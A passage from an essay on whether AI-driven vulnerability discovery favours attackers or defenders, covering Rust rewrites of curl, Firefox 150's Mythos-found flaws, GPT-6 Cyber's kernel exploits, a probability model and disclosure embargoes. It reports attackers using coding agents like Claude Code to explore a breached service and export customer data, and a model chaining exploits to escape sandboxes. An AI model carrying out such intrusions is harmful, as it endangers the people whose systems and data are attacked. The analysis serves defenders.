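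For curl, the flaws that a translation adds would offset some of the yearly gain. A mistake like the missing step in Bun could be a vulnerability if it affected the code that checks certificates. If a Rust version of curl introduced 14 new vulnerabilities, they would cancel a full year's benefit at 2026's rate. But developers need to fix the translation's mistakes only once, while the compiler prevents memory errors in every later change. That is the best argument for rewriting, and DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* relies on it when it says that bug-finding tools aren't enough.

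Stenberg believes in constant small improvements and rejects rewrites into any language. He argues that curl's value lies in its users, its developers and decades of not breaking the programs that depend on it, none of which an agent can copy. This is a strong argument against switching to an outsider's version, but a weaker one against a port like Bun's, whose developers translated their own program and moved to the new version together. Bun also had more to gain, because memory errors were among its main problems.

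A project can also replace only its most exposed parts. Google has rewritten sensitive parts of Android in Rust over several years, and Wallach reports substantially fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities since, though not zero. He would prioritize parsers, the code that reads files and messages from outside. He considers parsers written by hand in C or C++ arguably responsible for 80% of CVEs. But partial replacement can fail too. curl spent five years trying to use Hyper, a Rust library for HTTP, and then removed it. Stenberg discussed in an SE Radio interview why the last five percent of that work was so difficult.

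## Whether cheap confirmation favours attackers or defenders

Most programs will have neither a proof nor a memory-safe translation for years, so their users depend on someone fixing flaws before an attacker exploits them. AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws, and either can confirm one by running a PoC. But only defenders need to know when no flaws are left, which no test can confirm.

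### The argument for attackers, and the replies

The case that attackers gain has four premises:

1. An attacker needs one flaw, while a defender has to close them all.
2. A working exploit is all the confirmation an attacker needs.
3. AI makes flaws cheaper to find.
4. Defenders also have to triage each flaw, write a patch and get users to install it.

In *The worst truism in information security*, Gaynor rejects the idea that an attacker needs only one flaw to win. Defenders win when an attack costs more than the attacker can gain from it, even if the system still has flaws. A *sandbox*, which limits what a program can reach on the computer, may force the attacker to find a second flaw to get out. Monitoring shifts the burden of avoiding mistakes to the attacker, because a single one can alert the defender.

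Firefox runs each website in a separate sandboxed process, so an attacker who takes over that process usually still needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer. Outside researchers used to escape the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the template objects from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, responded by freezing prototypes by default. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the model tried to escape this way many times and failed.

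Layered defences protect less against an attacker who can find flaws in every layer. Anthropic reports that Mythos chained four vulnerabilities into a browser exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Gaynor's economic reasoning still applies, but it relies on costs that AI reduces. Many programs also have few layers. A flaw in a library like curl gives the attacker whatever access the application that uses it has.

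A defender can act on a crash without a working exploit, while an attacker still has to turn that crash into control of a real target. Mozilla rates a flaw as high in severity if a sanitizer reports, for example, a use-after-free, and generally doesn't try to exploit it. The check is also reliable. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026), Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says there were fewer than 15 false positives in total.

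That step is getting easier too. In autumn 2026 OpenAI searched the Linux kernel for flaws with GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports working exploits for 948 flaws, compared with 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system. These exploits give full control of a machine to someone who can already run code on it, so an outsider would first need another flaw to run code there.

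The whole search cost about $1.21 million at OpenAI's usual prices, or roughly $1,300 per exploited flaw, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber*. A defender who spends that money can help protect every Linux user, but an attacker who needs only one exploit can stop much earlier. Cheaper searching therefore helps both sides, and which side benefits more depends largely on how quickly defenders can fix what they find.

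### What defenders have on their side

Defenders can search a program for flaws before they release it. If they remove a flaw then, attackers can never use it and no user has to install a patch. In May 2026 Mozilla planned to scan every change to Firefox as developers added it.

Companies that keep their source code secret also have an advantage over outsiders, who can't read it. Secrecy makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber had a recall of 40.3% in a test without access to source code. Open-source projects don't have this advantage, and developers often distribute JavaScript programs as source code.

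Developers can try to make published code misleading. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Tian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that rewrites a program without changing what it does. For example, it may add a step that appears to clean dangerous input but has no effect. Claude Code found every known vulnerability in the 40 original applications but only 45% of them in the rewritten versions. However, the vulnerabilities remain, and the rewriting would also mislead outside researchers who wanted to report them.

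Finally, defenders often get the strongest models first. Anthropic initially gave Mythos to about 50 partners, and OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers. It is unclear how long this head start will last. Anthropic said in May that it expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos soon, and that nobody yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse.

### Firefox 150 and the claim that flaws will run out

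Mozilla made the most optimistic case for defenders in April 2026, when it released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 in an earlier two-week search, including 14 of high severity.

One of the flaws had been in Firefox's code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents, for 20 years. Another resembled the FFmpeg flaw. A table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed a 16-bit number, and fuzzers had missed the flaw for years. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

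Some readers doubted the figure of 271. A commenter on Schneier's blog found only three bugs credited to Claude in the release notes. Mozilla replied that those three came from an earlier batch, and that it groups bugs found internally under a few CVEs. Three such CVEs in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs, including some that Mozilla had found by other means.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) argues from this work that attackers will lose an advantage if machines can find every flaw that human experts can. (A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about.) Attackers used to benefit from flaws that only experts could find, because they could spend months looking for one, while defenders didn't have the resources to examine a whole browser that closely. Mozilla had seen no kind of vulnerability that humans could find but Mythos couldn't, and none that an elite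 researcher couldn't have found. It concluded that defects are finite and that "we are entering a world where we can finally find them all".

By November GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox, nearly half as many as the 180 in April. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Grinstead as saying that this followed hardening with "multiple generations of frontier models". Some of the 81 may be in newer code, but they suggest that Mythos had left many flaws behind. Mozilla had acknowledged in May that more latent bugs remained. The new findings don't disprove the claim that defects are finite.

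A finite number of flaws can still be very large, and developers keep adding new ones. Comparing Mythos with experts also can't reveal a kind of flaw that neither would recognise. Mozilla thinks such flaws are unlikely because engineers designed Firefox in modules that people can reason about. But in a footnote to its article, it warns that AI-written code could outgrow human understanding, with bugs becoming more complex at least as fast as the tools improve.

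Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, provided they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly.

### A model of the race

Suppose a program has 20 flaws and the defender fixes 90% of them, leaving two. An attacker finds each remaining flaw with a probability of 30%, independently of the other. The chance of missing both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so the attacker has a 51% chance of finding at least one. With *n* flaws left and a probability *p* of finding each, the formula is:

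Chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Each of the other rows changes one or two assumptions. All the inputs are invented, so only the direction and rough size of the differences between rows matter.

| Situation | Flaws left | Chance of finding each | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 30% | 51% |
| The attacker has a better tool | 2 | 60% | 84% |
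| The attacker needs both flaws, one in each layer | 2 | 30% | 9% |
| The attacker uses the defender's tool | 2 | 5% | 10% |
| Same tool, but one fix is not installed | 3 | 90% for the unfixed flaw, 5% for the others | 91% |
| Half of the 18 fixes are not installed | 11 | 30% | 98% |
| New code adds two flaws | 4 | 30% | 76% |
| No fixes are installed | 20 | 30% | 99.9% |

If attackers and defenders use the same tool, who benefits depends on whether users install fixes before attackers exploit the flaws. Once users have installed every fix, the tool will find few flaws, because those that remain are the ones it tends to miss. If even one fix is missing, an attacker can probably use the tool to find that flaw, as the defender did.

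The row on layers supports Gaynor. An attacker who needs both flaws has a 9% chance instead of 51%, even if the defender finds nothing more. This assumes the two layers fail independently. An AI that is good at escaping sandboxes could raise the chance considerably.

New code helps the attacker less if the defender scans it before release. If the scan has a 90% chance of catching each of the two new flaws, the attacker's chance rises from 51% to only about 54%. But over ten releases with two new flaws each, the same scanner misses two of the 20 on average, which brings the total remaining to four. The supply of flaws runs out only if defenders find old flaws faster than new code adds ones that their tools miss.

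The model has only one attacker. If five attackers searched independently and each had a 51% chance of succeeding, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did. Real attackers often use similar tools, so their searches would overlap and the true figure would be lower.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

Overlap between searches also determines whether defenders' fixes remove the flaws that attackers already have. Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied this using a database of zero-day exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, written for the research organisation RAND. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws. The exploits and their flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, according to slides in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017).

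The share of flaws found by others depends heavily on the length of the period. The Intercept (2017) reports that it reached 40% over the database's full 14 years. The article also quotes Jason Healey of Columbia University, who objected that RAND counted only flaws that became public. If two governments or criminal groups secretly held the same flaw, the study would have missed the overlap.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap than RAND did. It examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities and estimated that at least two parties independently discovered 15% to 20% of them within a year. For Android, the share was already 20% within 90 days. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because RAND studied flaws in a private collection, and a flaw that stays in one for years is probably harder to find than a typical flaw.

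AI has probably increased the overlap since then, as the daily duplicate reports to the Linux kernel suggest. Business Today reports that 588 of the 948 kernel flaws GPT-6 Cyber exploited were previously unknown, so someone already knew about the other 360 (38%). Those 360 may have become known over a long period, so the 38% isn't a yearly rate and can't be compared directly with the 2017 figures.

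The more often attackers and defenders find the same flaws, the more likely it is that a flaw defenders fix is one an attacker has been saving, so secret exploits should stop working sooner. But an attacker is also more likely to find a flaw that a defender is keeping secret while repairing it.

### From discovery to an installed fix

By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14%). Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches. But six months later, the dashboard's patch count still equalled only 12% of the disclosed flaws of all severities. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and nobody had started work on many of the flaws.

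Companies that fix their own code can work faster than volunteers. Anthropic says its business customers used its scanning tool to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

Sending a patch with the report can speed up the repair. OpenAI gave the Linux kernel's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. After ten days and a manual review, the main version of the kernel had fixes for 61 flaws and another 43 patches were in preparation, according to Hardwareluxx. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linus Torvalds, who wrote in early November that fixes were coming in faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true". Once the kernel is fixed, the companies that put Linux into phones, servers and other devices still have to pass each fix on.

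A published patch helps attackers as well as users. Attackers can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong, then attack people who haven't updated. This can be much easier than finding a new flaw because the patch narrows the search to a few lines. An incomplete patch may also point attackers towards a variant of the flaw that still works.

AI can do part of this work. On ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit a specified vulnerability on a remote target, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for its predecessor. This suggests that users have less time to install an update than they did when every exploit required an expert. However, the score doesn't show how long an exploit takes, and it isn't a direct measure of how well a model can use a patch, since a patch may reveal less about the flaw than the benchmark does.

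### Whether secrecy still protects users

The period of secrecy in coordinated disclosure is called an *embargo*. By convention, finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, whichever comes first. The embargo gives maintainers time to write the patch and then users time to install it.

Both parts protect less than they used to. The first works only if no attacker finds the flaw independently. At RAND's yearly rate, the chance that someone else finds and publishes a flaw within 90 days is about one in 70. The Android figure for the same period is one in five. The other finders are often researchers who will also report the flaw, so neither figure is the chance of an attack. Still, if many people run similar scanners on the same code, secrecy probably delays attackers less.

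The second part works only if attackers can't infer the flaw from the patch. Mozilla usually keeps detailed reports private for several months after a fix to protect users who update slowly. In May it published a small sample early because other projects urgently needed the information. The Linux kernel goes much further by treating AI-found bugs as public, and curl has made its minor reports public.

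Ending all embargoes would be a mistake. Nobody reported the FFmpeg flaw for sixteen years, and publishing a flaw like that before a patch exists would give attackers something they might not have found. A shorter embargo makes more sense when a widely available scanner finds a flaw on its first run, since others can do the same. But a shorter embargo helps users only if someone has time to write the patch. If a volunteer project has hundreds of reports to handle, attackers may just learn about the flaw earlier.

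### Attackers' use of AI in 2026

Attackers have begun to use the same tools. Tian and colleagues cite OALABS researchers who analysed attack logs and found attackers using Claude Code and Codex to identify vulnerable services and develop exploits. These are ordinary coding agents, so attackers don't have to wait for access to a restricted security model.

Tian and colleagues also describe an intrusion that Anthropic reported. The attacker exploited a flaw that let them run code in a victim's browser, then used Claude Code to explore the service's internal interfaces and export customer data. AI helped after the break-in, and nothing in the account indicates that it found the original flaw. This matters for the argument about layers because AI reduces the effort needed for the later steps of an attack too.

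The total number of attacks is harder to interpret. ITPro reports that monthly vulnerability disclosures more than doubled from the start of the year, according to figures Google's threat researchers published in October. The number of exploited vulnerabilities rose similarly. If both doubled, attackers were exploiting about the same share of a much larger number. That fits the view that faster disclosure gives attackers more vulnerabilities to exploit. The rise in exploitation could also mean that defenders are detecting more attacks, and neither trend shows how many of the attackers used AI.

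Successful attackers also have no reason to publish their methods. The known cases establish that some attackers use AI, but they can't show how many zero-days attackers have found with it.

### Who gains in the short run and the long run

In the short run, the evidence suggests that attackers benefit wherever defenders find flaws faster than they can fix them. Anthropic describes the present as a risky period before a safer future in which developers catch bugs before release. It has a commercial interest in this view because it sells tools for that future, but its own patch figures support its claim about the present risk. Better scanners alone won't shorten this period, because maintainers already have more confirmed flaws than they can repair.

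In the long run, well-funded vendors have a good chance of gaining an advantage over attackers because they can scan every change, add layers of defence and deliver updates to most users. The transition will be expensive even for them. Jacobs reports in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* that some technology executives expect to reassign thousands of engineers for months. Mozilla's claim that defenders can win "decisively" seems too strong given the 81 later flaws, but its defences don't have to be perfect to make attacks on Firefox much more expensive.

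Volunteer projects may gain less. Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, warns that many maintainers lack both access to the best tools and the capacity to act on the results. Attackers can scan these projects' software even when the maintainers can't. Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian argues that AI could widen the gap between large companies and the unpaid people whose software those companies use.

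Outside help could change this if it includes repairs. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme with Trail of Bits in which security engineers review AI findings and help maintainers patch them. The help would have to continue as long as the software keeps changing.

Devices that never receive updates are worse off in both the short run and the long run. A router with all 20 flaws stays in the last row of the model, even if its manufacturer fixes them in newer products. Public fixes to components it shares with other devices can also show attackers what to try. The owner can restrict access to the router from the internet or replace it. A safer language or a proof can protect the replacement but not the router already in use.
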